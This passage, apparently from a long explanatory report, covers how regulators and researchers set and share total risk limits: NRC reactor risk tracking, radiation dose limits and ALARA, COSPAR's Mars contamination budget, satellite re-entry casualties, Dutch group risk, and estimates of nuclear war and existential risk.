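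The NRC has two safeguards against this. First, if evidence such as a partial risk assessment or the plant's history suggests that a plant's total is "considerably higher" than 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it, even when the proposed increase is very small. Second, the NRC tells owners to track cumulative risk. With each request, they should list every earlier change submitted for approval but not yet built into the risk model, along with the calculated increase from each. When the numbers come close to the limits, they should also report the combined effect of past changes and whether the plant's risk is rising or falling.

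One stated purpose of this record is to show that an owner does not use risk assessment only to "systematically increase risk". Owners may also list past changes that made the plant safer. Reviewers can use the record to notice risk building up over successive changes, but there is no fixed limit on the sum of very small increases, and owners follow the guide voluntarily.

Adding up the separate increases can also give the wrong total, because changes interact. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 200 years and suffers core damage if both of its backup generators then fail. Each generator fails independently 1 percent of the time, so core damage occurs 0.5 times per million reactor-years. Testing one generator less often doubles its chance of failure, which adds 0.5 per million. The same change to the other generator looks equally harmless when compared with the original plant, because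 it also adds 0.5. But making both changes raises the frequency to 2 per million, an increase of 1.5 rather than the 1 obtained by adding the separate increases.

This is why the baseline should include past changes. The second request would then show its real effect, an increase of 1 per million, which is no longer in Region III.

Some effects on risk are not in any model. The NRC acknowledges that nobody can yet calculate how the quality of a plant's management affects its risk. NRC staff worry most about changes that affect a large class of equipment at once, since these could create new shared causes of failure. When the effects are uncertain, the staff expect owners to introduce such changes in stages and watch how the equipment performs. The guide also leaves out changes that owners may make without the NRC's approval, which enter the calculation only when someone updates the risk model.

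### Several reactors on one site

The benchmark for core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to each reactor separately, but a family living a mile from four reactors bears the risk from all four. If all four are at the benchmark and their accidents are independent, the site will have a core damage accident about once every 2,500 years on average. To keep the whole site at 1 in 10,000 a year, each reactor would have to be at 1 in 40,000.

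If every accident had a shared cause, such as an earthquake that disabled all four reactors, the chance of an accident on the site would be only 1 in 10,000 a year, but all four cores would melt at once. The average number of damaged cores would be the same as if accidents happened independently, although a shared accident could produce a much larger release and leave the staff with four emergencies to handle. At Fukushima, hydrogen from the third reactor spread through shared ventilation pipes and blew up the building of the fourth, whose reactor held no fuel at the time. An analyst who studied each reactor separately could easily have missed that risk.

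Twelve small reactors may generate as much electricity as one large reactor, but a limit per reactor allows them twelve times as many core damage events. Each event would probably be less serious because a small core contains less radioactive material. Designers of small reactors also often aim for much lower core damage frequencies. A limit in proportion to electricity produced, like the one the advisers proposed in 1980, would allow the twelve small reactors the same total number of events as the large one.

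### Lifetime limits for people

Unlike a past year of safe reactor operation, a worker's past radiation doses still carry risk, because cancer may appear decades after exposure.

Radiation doses are usually measured in millisieverts (mSv), which account for how harmful different kinds of radiation are. People receive about 2 or 3 mSv a year from natural sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, recommends that workers receive an average of no more than 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

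The ICRP chose these figures in 1990 by working out what yearly dose would keep a worker's risk tolerable over a whole career. It calculated the risk to someone who received the same dose every year from age 18 to 65. At 50 mSv a year, the chance of eventually dying from the radiation was 8.6 percent, which the ICRP judged too high. At 20 mSv a year, the lifetime dose was about 1,000 mSv and the chance of death was 3.6 percent, which it considered just tolerable.

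A worker who receives 50, 30 and 20 mSv in three successive years has reached the five-year limit of 100 mSv. The employer must then find the worker a job away from radiation for the next two years. After that the count restarts, although the old doses still add to the worker's cancer risk. Restarting the count is less dangerous here than for an activity that could go on forever, because a career ends. Even someone who always received the maximum dose would reach only about 940 mSv in 47 years.

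American workers have a looser limit of 50 mSv every year, with no limit on the five-year average. Forty-seven years at that limit would add up to 2,350 mSv and, at a risk of about 4 percent per 1,000 mSv, a 9 percent chance of a fatal cancer. Very few workers receive anywhere near that much radiation.

Since 2022, NASA has limited the total radiation an astronaut may receive from spaceflight to 600 mSv over a career. NASA derived this limit from a 3 percent average risk of dying from cancer caused by radiation, calculated for a 35-year-old woman, and applied it to everyone. Women and younger people generally face a higher risk from the same dose. NASA's previous limits varied with age and sex, which allowed women less time in space than men.

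Six months on the International Space Station gives an astronaut a dose of roughly 50 to 100 mSv, which counts toward NASA's career limit of 600 mSv. Astronauts close to the limit cannot take a mission that would put them over it. A return trip to Mars could mean a dose of about 1,000 mSv, so NASA would have to waive the limit even for someone who had never flown before.

Dose limits for individuals do not limit the total harm to a workforce. If a job involves a total of 1,000 mSv of exposure, an employer can share it among 10 workers at 100 mSv each or 100 workers at 10 mSv each. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the expected number of fatal cancers is 0.04 either way. Regulators therefore also require exposures to be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Employers must reduce doses where practical, even if every worker is well below the limit.

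### The dispute over small doses

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to "adopt science-based radiation limits" and to reconsider ALARA. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has since stopped using the principle. In the summer of 2026, the NRC proposed to drop it too. The proposal would keep the dose limits the same but require employers to take stricter precautions as workers' possible doses approached them. The change was not yet final when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it in late August.

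ALARA rests on the *linear no-threshold model*, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* Under this model, the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose, so a hundred doses of 1 mSv are as dangerous as one dose of 100 mSv. Critics of the model dispute that these small risks add up. They believe that the body can repair the damage from small doses, so a hundred of them, spread over enough time, might do no harm at all.

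Evidence on the effects of very small radiation doses is hard to get. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the linear model predicts about four extra cancer deaths. About 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of cancer anyway, and that number would typically vary by about 40 through chance, so a study would need millions of people to detect the effect.

Defenders of the model point out that even a small dose can damage DNA, and that studies of large workforces have found effects at fairly low doses. In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation*, Richardson and colleagues (2023) reported on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose with the workers' total dose, and the rise per unit of dose was no smaller among those with less than about 100 mSv. The researchers had no direct records of who smoked, but the effect remained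 when they left out lung cancer.

Critics reply that results at low doses are inconsistent, and that treating every dose as harmful makes nuclear power more expensive and can frighten people into more dangerous choices, such as a badly planned evacuation. In 2021, the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the linear model. The study of nuclear workers makes it difficult to argue that doses of several tens of millisieverts over a career are harmless, but it cannot establish whether doses of 1 or 2 millisieverts are harmful.

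Dropping ALARA would matter most if the linear model is right and doses rise. Suppose 500 workers at a plant receive an average of 1 mSv a year. Over 40 years, the model predicts about 0.8 fatal cancers from their exposure. If the average rose to 5 mSv, the model would predict four, although a typical worker would still receive a tenth of the American limit.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and was not lowering its standards. McDermott reports that Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors, while companies that design small ones could move faster. The NRC says that its dose limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects. Under the linear model, however, a dose below the limit can still cause cancer, though it is less likely to than a higher dose.

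## Has a total risk ever been shared among many independent actors?

Aviation and nuclear regulators can limit what each operator does because nobody may fly an airliner or run a reactor without their approval. A total risk is harder to limit when the people who add to it answer to different governments. In the 1960s an international committee of scientists tried to limit the total risk of carrying microbes to Mars by giving each country a share. US agencies have since considered limiting the total danger from falling satellites, and Dutch engineers have proposed a national limit on the risk of accidents that kill many people at once.

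### How many microbes could go to Mars?

Scientists who hoped to find life on Mars feared that spacecraft would bring microbes from Earth, which might multiply there and confuse the search. In 1959 NASA ordered the sterilization of any payload that might hit another world. According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), a history of the subject, the agency soon realized that it could not kill every microbe without damaging the equipment. It therefore had to decide how much risk to accept.

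The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman published a way to calculate this in 1965, and revised it the next year in *Avoiding the Contamination of Mars*. They started from the whole program of exploration instead of a single flight. They wanted a 99.9 percent chance of completing the planned experiments before any microbe from Earth contaminated the planet, which left a total risk of 1 in 1,000. Their formula was approximately:

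total risk = (number of landers × microbes released per lander × chance that a microbe multiplies and spreads) + (number of flybys and orbiters × chance that each hits Mars)

Simple multiplication is accurate enough for so small a total. With the numbers in the revised version, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Two countries would send about 60 landers before people reached Mars, perhaps in 1984. Each lander would carry 20 experiments and have a 90 percent chance of landing safely, after which each experiment would have a 10 percent chance of success. Sixty landers would therefore produce about 108 successful experiments.
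2. Sagan and Coleman "arbitrarily" gave half of the total risk to the landers and half to about 30 flybys and orbiters. Each half was 1 in 2,000.
3. They assumed that a microbe released on Mars had a 1 in 100 chance of contaminating a significant area. All 60 landers together could therefore release an average of 0.05 microbes, or one microbe for every 1,200 landers.
4. An unsterilized flyby or orbiter that hit Mars by accident would probably contaminate it. Each of the 30 could therefore have at most a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting the planet.

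Sagan and Coleman published a limit of 4 in 100,000 for each flyby or orbiter. Thirty spacecraft at that limit would carry a total risk of 1.2 in 1,000, more than the entire budget. *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, which followed a NASA meeting in December 1965, corrected the figure to about 2 in 100,000.

By then the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, had used the formula to set limits. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) recalled in *Contamination of Mars* that each member present at a study group in Florence in May 1964 gave a best estimate for every number in the formula. COSPAR then adopted two limits. Each lander could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single living microbe, and each unsterilized flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet.

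Engineers planned to use heat to meet the limit for landers. Every two hours at 135°C would kill about 90 percent of the remaining heat-resistant microbes. A lander might start with 100 million of them, so 24 hours of heating would leave an average of one surviving microbe per 10,000 landers.

The limits did not match the number of spacecraft anyone expected to launch. According to the 1965 critique, about 555 landers, each launched at COSPAR's limit, would have used up the landers' half of the total. With a more realistic 30 landers and 30 other spacecraft, the total would have allowed each lander a 1 in 600 chance of carrying a microbe, but each flyby or orbiter only a 1 in 60,000 chance of hitting Mars. COSPAR's rule was therefore too strict for landers by a factor of about 17 and too loose for the other spacecraft by a factor of almost 2.

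### Dividing the total among countries

In 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended that all missions together have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration", the time scientists would need to search it for life. One version of this period ran from 1968 to 1988. COSPAR formally agreed to the limit in 1969, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006).

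COSPAR divided the total among countries:

| Country | Allowed chance of contaminating a planet | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% |
| Soviet Union | 4.4 in 10,000 | 44% |
| All other countries together | 1.2 in 10,000 | 12% |

NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions, taking into account each mission's type and how many similar ones would follow. A contractor, Exotech Systems, kept a record of the estimated risk from missions already flown. The two Viking missions, which landed on Mars in 1976, each started with an allotment of 0.72 in 10,000. After earlier Mariner missions succeeded, the officer raised their combined allotment to 2 in 10,000, or 45 percent of the American share.

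Giving a probe's share of the risk to a later mission once the probe has safely passed Mars has the same effect as restarting the count after every ten safe steps, even though the probe no longer needs that share. Suppose two missions each have half of the risk budget, and the second gets the whole budget if the first succeeds. Before either mission launches, the plan's total risk is about one and a half times the allowed amount.

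*New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* estimated that each Viking lander had a 6 in a million chance of contaminating the planet. Together, the two landers would have used only 6 percent of the risk NASA had allotted them.

### Why COSPAR gave up the total

Analysts estimated a mission's risk by multiplying the number of microbes on board by the chances that a microbe would survive sterilization and the journey, reach the surface, escape from the spacecraft and grow. They could test some of these steps on Earth. NASA engineers injected bacteria into rocket engines, fired them and counted the survivors. They also shot tiny particles at contaminated spacecraft materials to see whether micrometeoroids would knock living microbes loose.

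Nobody could test whether Earth microbes would grow on Mars, and published estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as a factor of 10 billion between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Research Council. In 1978 one of the council's committees "reluctantly" recommended an estimate of less than 1 in 10 billion for the regions outside the polar caps.

This number determined how clean a spacecraft had to be. Suppose the total risk is fixed at 1 in 1,000. If a microbe has a 1 in 100 chance of growing and spreading, each of Sagan and Coleman's 60 landers may release less than a thousandth of a microbe on average. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, each may release about 83,000.

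Scientists also disagreed about how strict the rules should be while the number was uncertain. In 1967 the biologist Norman Horowitz and his colleagues argued that microbes sealed inside a spacecraft were so unlikely to escape and grow that cleaning its surfaces would be enough. Sagan and colleagues replied that the relevant probabilities were uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker standards, and would not treat a small risk as zero "when the stakes are very high". In *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, Steg and Cornell modeled the expected losses from failing to collect data as well as those from contamination, and suggested that the rules could be too strict under some conditions.

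In 1984 COSPAR replaced the total with categories based on a mission's destination and on whether it would fly past, orbit or land. The latest policy (COSPAR, 2026) has five categories. Category I covers places of no direct interest for understanding the origin of life, and the rules become stricter up to Category V, for spacecraft returning to Earth. Mission planners can usually look up the precautions they need without estimating the chance that a microbe will grow.

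Some numerical limits remained after the change. In 2006 a Mars lander that was not looking for life could carry about 300,000 heat-resistant spores, the level the Viking landers had reached before their final sterilization. This limit applies to each lander, so ten landers may carry ten times as many. COSPAR also still protects Mars for 50 years, but that period restarts with each spacecraft's launch.

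Scientists have proposed allowing each mission to an icy moon up to a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single microbe reaches depths warm enough for it to reproduce. Ten missions at that limit would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000, the total COSPAR once set for a whole planet.

### Falling satellites

Old satellites and used rocket stages often fall back to Earth, and some pieces survive re-entry. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that each object should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing or injuring someone on the ground. That chance depends on how large an area the debris endangers and how many people live beneath the orbit. For most orbits, an object reaches the limit when its surviving pieces endanger about 7 square meters, according to the FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023).

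A thousand re-entries a year, each at the limit, would cause 0.1 casualties a year on average, and 10,000 would cause one. When governments drew up these guidelines, few people expected companies to launch thousands of satellites and replace them every few years.

The FAA wrote its assessment for Congress, using an analysis by the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation. The assessment covered 12 large satellite constellations that companies had proposed by March 2021, and assumed that all would be fully operational by 2035. If debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survives re-entry, falling debris would kill or injure about 0.6 people a year by 2035, up from 0.07 in 2021. Debris would also have a 0.07 percent chance of bringing down an aircraft each year.

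About 10,000 satellites a year would re-enter, so the average risk from each would be about 1 in 16,000, and every satellite could meet the guideline. The 2035 figure, 0.61 before rounding, is the average number of people killed or injured in a year. The chance of at least one casualty in a year is about 46 percent. The FAA at one point wrongly describes the figure as a 61 percent chance of a death.

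Any one person's risk would still be only about 1 in 15 billion a year. The FAA considers individual risk a better measure than total risk because casualties from falling debris are rare. But, like a de minimis rule, a limit on individual risk would hardly restrain the total. If each person's risk were 1 in a billion a year, debris would still hit about nine people a year in a population of 9 billion.

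More than 85 percent of the projected risk came from Starlink. The Aerospace Corporation assumed that each satellite could leave three pieces of about 300 grams, while SpaceX said that its satellites burned up completely. In an October 2023 letter quoted by KTVZ, SpaceX called the FAA's claims "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate". It also complained that the Aerospace Corporation had not considered SpaceX's analysis, Geo News (2023) reported. The FAA had already acknowledged that if SpaceX was right, the risk would rise very little. Without Starlink's share, the projection for 2035 falls to about 0.09 casualties a year.

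Past re-entries could not settle the dispute. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell had counted 358 Starlink satellites that had fallen out of orbit, according to SpaceNews. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the rule of three excludes only a risk above about 0.8 percent per satellite, more than 80 times the guideline. Searching for surviving fragments would provide more evidence than waiting for casualties.

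Since 2019, US guidance has advised operators of large constellations to limit the cumulative risk to people on the ground, but it sets no numerical limit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, asked for comments on whether to regulate the total. Companies with large constellations generally preferred a limit for each satellite, while other commenters preferred one for the whole constellation. When the FAA reported to Congress in September 2023, the FCC still assessed each satellite separately. The FAA also proposed strict limits on uncontrolled re-entries of rocket upper stages, which are heavier than individual satellites and more likely to survive.

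The FAA pointed out that regulators would also have to decide how to share an annual limit. If a total of 0.1 casualties a year were split equally among 12 constellations, each operator would get about 0.008, whether it disposed of 50 satellites a year or 5,000. A first-come, first-served rule could let one large company use the whole limit. Regulators would have to decide whether to count a satellite's risk in the year it launches or the year it re-enters, which is hard to predict.

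### A national limit on deaths in the Netherlands

Satellites endanger people one at a time, but an explosion at a chemical plant can kill hundreds. Safety engineers call the risk of many deaths in one accident *group risk*. They plot how often accidents might happen against how many people they would kill. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* calls this plot an F-N curve.

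*Acceptable risk as a basis for design* (Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben, 1998) argues that the degree of protection is a political choice, which a society should express as an acceptable probability of failure. Under its approach, the government first limits the yearly deaths that one kind of activity may cause nationwide. Engineers then work out from this limit how safe each installation must be.

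The limit covers the average number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies from year to year. Including the variation makes the rule stricter for large accidents. Suppose there are n independent plants, and each has a probability p per year of an accident that kills N people. The standard deviation of yearly deaths is about N × √(n × p). For rare accidents this is much larger than the average, which can be left out. If the national limit is L, the limit for each plant is then:

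p = L² ÷ (9 × n × N²)

With a national limit of 3 and 1,000 plants, each plant may have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills ten people, and at most a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills 100. Doubling the number of plants halves the limit for each.

This works only if accidents at different plants are independent. If one flood could cause an accident at all 1,000 plants at once, the limit for each would have to be another 1,000 times stricter.

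For hazardous sites, the Dutch government used the same two values, 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for 100 deaths. But it applied them to each site as a guide, and local authorities could accept a higher risk if they justified it. The guide did not become stricter as the number of sites grew, so it did not limit the total national risk.

### What sharing a total requires

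To share a total risk, people have to agree on the total, know roughly how many participants there will be, estimate how much risk each one adds, and have someone who can refuse permission. Each of the three attempts failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

| | Missions to Mars | Falling satellites | Dutch hazardous sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 in 1,000 per planet, until 1984 | US guidance without a number | Proposed by engineers |
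| Number of participants | Forecasts of future missions | Companies' plans, which may change | Known to the authorities |
| Estimates | Growth on Mars almost unknown | Survival of debris disputed but testable | Based on models and past accidents |
| Who can refuse | Each government, for its own missions | US agencies, for part of the traffic | Dutch authorities |

COSPAR agreed on a total risk partly because only two countries were sending spacecraft to the planets. Europe, India, China and the United Arab Emirates have since sent missions to Mars. Under the old division, they would have had to share 12 percent of the total, or persuade the United States and Russia to give up part of their shares.

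COSPAR also could not check whether a country stayed within its share. Sagan and Coleman warned in their original calculation that American sterilization would not be enough unless the Soviet Union sterilized its landers too. By 1967 some scientists were arguing that the standards were pointless because Soviet spacecraft might already have carried microbes to Mars. The Outer Space Treaty of that year obliges governments to avoid harmful contamination and to supervise private missions, but COSPAR describes its own policy as not legally binding.

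US regulators can refuse a license for satellites, but about a dozen countries can launch objects into space, and the FAA cannot stop a foreign company from launching abroad. If an operator launched half of a 100-satellite constellation on foreign rockets, the FAA would probably have to leave those 50 satellites out of any total risk it calculated. The agency also said that it would not regulate the cumulative risk from constellations if the FCC began to do so. The FCC has more influence over foreign operators because they need its approval to serve customers in the United States.

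## What do yearly risk estimates imply for humanity's long-run survival?

Forecasters state the risk of a global catastrophe per year, per century, or with no end date. Comparing these figures, or working out what they imply for humanity's future, requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time.

### Converting between periods

| Starting figure | Result | Calculation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
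| Yearly risk r | Risk over n years | 1 − (1 − r)^n | The rate stays the same for n years |
| Risk R over n years | Yearly risk | 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n) | Every year in the period is equally dangerous |
| Risk R over one century | Risk over k centuries | 1 − (1 − R)^k | Every later century is like the first |
| Yearly risk r | Average wait for the catastrophe | 1/r years | The rate never changes |

A 10 percent risk this century could mean a steady 0.105 percent a year, or 1.05 percent a year for one decade followed by 90 years with no risk. The next century would be as dangerous as this one in the first case, but might be safe in the second. A figure with no stated period, such as "a 10 percent chance of doom", can't be converted to a yearly risk.

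### Nuclear war

Martin Hellman's *Nuclear War*, an essay from late in the Cold War, compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette played with a 600-chamber revolver and one bullet. Someone who spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger once a day has about a 5 percent chance of dying in the first month. Similarly, there is a small chance every day that a regional war will escalate, a warning system will fail or an official will make a rash decision. Hellman, a Stanford engineer, wrote that over a century these chances make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

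Any constant yearly risk makes war certain eventually, but a claim about a single century is much stronger. A 95 percent chance of war within 100 years requires a risk of about 3 percent a year. Hellman also argued that war would still be inevitable if the number of weapons were halved. But if that halved a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of war within a century would fall from 63 to 39 percent. War would not be inevitable if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future years stayed finite.

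Hellman's later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk of a major nuclear war at roughly 1 percent a year, with a range of a third of a percent to 3 percent. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, that adds up to a 57 percent chance of such a war, with a range of 25 to 92 percent.

Hellman reached the estimate by ruling out higher and lower ones. The world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, counting from 1955. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of surviving that long would be only about 1 in 1,000, so the true risk is probably lower. He thought 0.1 percent a year was too low, because it would mean that deterrence could continue for about 1,000 years before the danger became large. At one crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis every 66 years, there would be about 15 in that time, and he thought at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

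Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at 1 in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year from these crises alone, while Bundy's imply about 0.015 percent, well below Hellman's lower limit.

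A count of wars leaves out the evidence from near misses. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until a burst tire led to a crash in 2000. Its tires had been failing at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. An analyst could have seen the danger before anyone died. Historians learned of a nuclear near miss decades after the Cuban crisis. A Soviet submarine captain under attack by American destroyers had reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it.

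Hellman knew the risk was not constant. He thought the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably accounted for more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. He used a constant rate because nobody can tell when the next such month will come.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modeled one route to war in more detail. In their scenario, the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. In the preprint of the article, the calculation goes as follows:

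1. A sensor wrongly indicates an attack. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year about possible attacks.
2. The warning looks serious enough for a higher-level conference. The United States had none of these in four of the seven years and two in each of the other three.
3. Officers pass the warning to the country's leaders.
4. The leaders order a launch before anyone discovers the mistake.

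The yearly risk is the rate of false alarms multiplied by the chance that each later safeguard fails. During a crisis, a warning from a single sensor might be enough. The researchers assumed that a crisis most likely happens once in 50 years and lasts between 13 and 30 days.

No false alarm has ever led to a launch, so the chances of the last two steps have to be estimated from a record with no failures. The estimate starts with a prior that treats every probability as equally likely, then updates it using the past false alarms. Because the record is so short, the result depends heavily on the choice of prior.

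Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values. The average risk was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 percent.

Over 50 years, that 90 percent interval implies a chance of war between 1 and 97 percent. The record of peace makes the highest rates less likely, since a 7 percent yearly risk would leave only a 5 percent chance of 40 years without war. The result is still too uncertain to serve as a forecast, but it is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. Over 50 years, that would reduce the chance of war from 36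 to 14 percent.

Surveys of experts give lower figures. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. They also collected earlier surveys, including one from 2022 about nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity.

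| Estimate | Event | Risk per year | Risk over 100 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | 0.33% to 3% | 28% to 95% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | Inadvertent war between the US and Russia | 0.9% | 60% |
| Experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 22% |
| Experts, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity killed | 0.11% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |

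The conversion is safest for the 2022 survey, because its experts gave forecasts for three dates. Their medians were 1 percent by 2030, 3.4 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2100, all equivalent to 0.11 or 0.12 percent a year. The 2024 experts forecast only to 2045, so extending their rate to a full century goes beyond their forecasts. They also expected the rate to depend on events. The median participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought a set of six policies, including better crisis communications, would halve it.

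### One in six

Humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war that killed 10 million people. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, one from which it would not recover, at about 1 in 6 over the next century.

The largest part is a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human values. Ord put engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity at 1 in 30 each, and other known human-made risks at 1 in 50. He put nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. If the risks were independent, the formula would give a total of about 18 percent, close to Ord's rounded figure.

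These numbers are Ord's judgments. The 2024 survey implies a 22 percent chance per century of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, which is about 200 times Ord's figure for a nuclear war that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The two estimates are compatible if only about one in 200 wars of the first kind would do such permanent damage.

If the risk were 1 in 6 in every century, humanity would have a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord therefore argued that humanity needs to reach *existential security*, a lasting state in which the risk is very low. His 1 in 6 estimate is only for this century. It allows for people responding to the danger, and he thought the risk would be about 1 in 3 if they carried on as usual.

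### Humanity's survival so far

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 6 every century, the chance of surviving this long would be about 1 in 10^158, so most of the danger in Ord's estimate must be new.

The same record sets an upper limit on natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. By the rule of three, 200,000 years without extinction rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a natural extinction risk above about 1 in 67,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated the limit for several standards of evidence in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had a 10 percent chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The limit covers only dangers that were present throughout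 that time, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI.

Survivors may also have a misleading record, a problem that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the *anthropic shadow*. Suppose each of 100 planets has a 50 percent chance of being struck by an asteroid, and each strike has a 90 percent chance of wiping out all potential observers. On average, 50 planets escape, five are struck but keep their observers, and 45 are left with nobody to keep records. Only five of the 55 surviving planets, or about one in 11, have a strike in their past, although half of all the planets were hit. Survivors who took their own records as typical would badly underestimate the danger.

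In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that this effect does not bias risk estimates in the way these authors feared. Survival is more likely when the risk is low, so the fact that people are alive to look at the record is itself evidence that the risk is low.

In the asteroid example, people find no strike in their planet's past and wonder whether the chance of one was 50 percent or 1 percent. If they take their survival for granted, the chance of finding no strike is about 91 percent in the first case and 99.9 percent in the second, so the finding hardly helps them choose. But before anyone knew whether the planet would survive, the chance that it would escape a strike was 50 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. On Thomas's view, they should compare these last two numbers, as they would in ordinary statistics. That comparison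 favors the lower risk almost two to one.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad makes this view appealing. A prisoner who survives because all 50 marksmen miss would be foolish to conclude nothing from it just because he could not have wondered about it if he had died. The natural explanation is that the marksmen did not mean to hit him. It is less clear that our survival suggests low risk if the universe contains so many inhabited planets that some would survive whatever the risk. In that case, our survival is still evidence of low risk if the relevant fact is that *this* planet survived, but it is little evidence if the relevant fact is only that *some* planet did.

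The dispute matters much less for nuclear war. Most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them, so the absence of one since 1945 is fairly ordinary evidence about the risk.

### Inventions from an urn

Humanity's past also provides little evidence about the dangers of technologies that nobody has invented yet. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far, but they keep drawing, and they cannot put a ball back because they cannot un-invent a technology.

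Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people. He concluded that some level of technology may make devastation almost certain unless the world develops much stronger policing and global cooperation. He acknowledged that such powers would create their own dangers.

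In this picture, the risk comes with each invention instead of each year. As with AI releases, slowing down lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time well, for example to prepare for dangerous inventions.

### Does high risk make prevention more valuable?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* that a high existential risk can make reducing it less important. Many people who believe the risk is high conclude instead that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, because so many future lives depend on it.

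Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth the same. The average number of centuries it survives is then:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

With a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity survives five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving every later century as dangerous as before, raises the average to six. The gain is one century for any constant risk, because when the risk is higher, people avert a larger danger but have less future to save. Removing a tenth of this century's risk always adds a tenth of a century.

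Humanity's chance of long-run survival is higher if the yearly risk later falls sharply. Philosophers use the term *time of perils* hypothesis for the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period.

| Risk per century | Average number of centuries survived | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 forever | 5 | 1 |
| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 100 | 83 | 17 |
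| 1 in 6 for one century, then 1 in 10,000 | 8,333 | 1,667 |
| 1 in 6 for ten centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 1,619 | 324 |
| 1 in 6 for 50 centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

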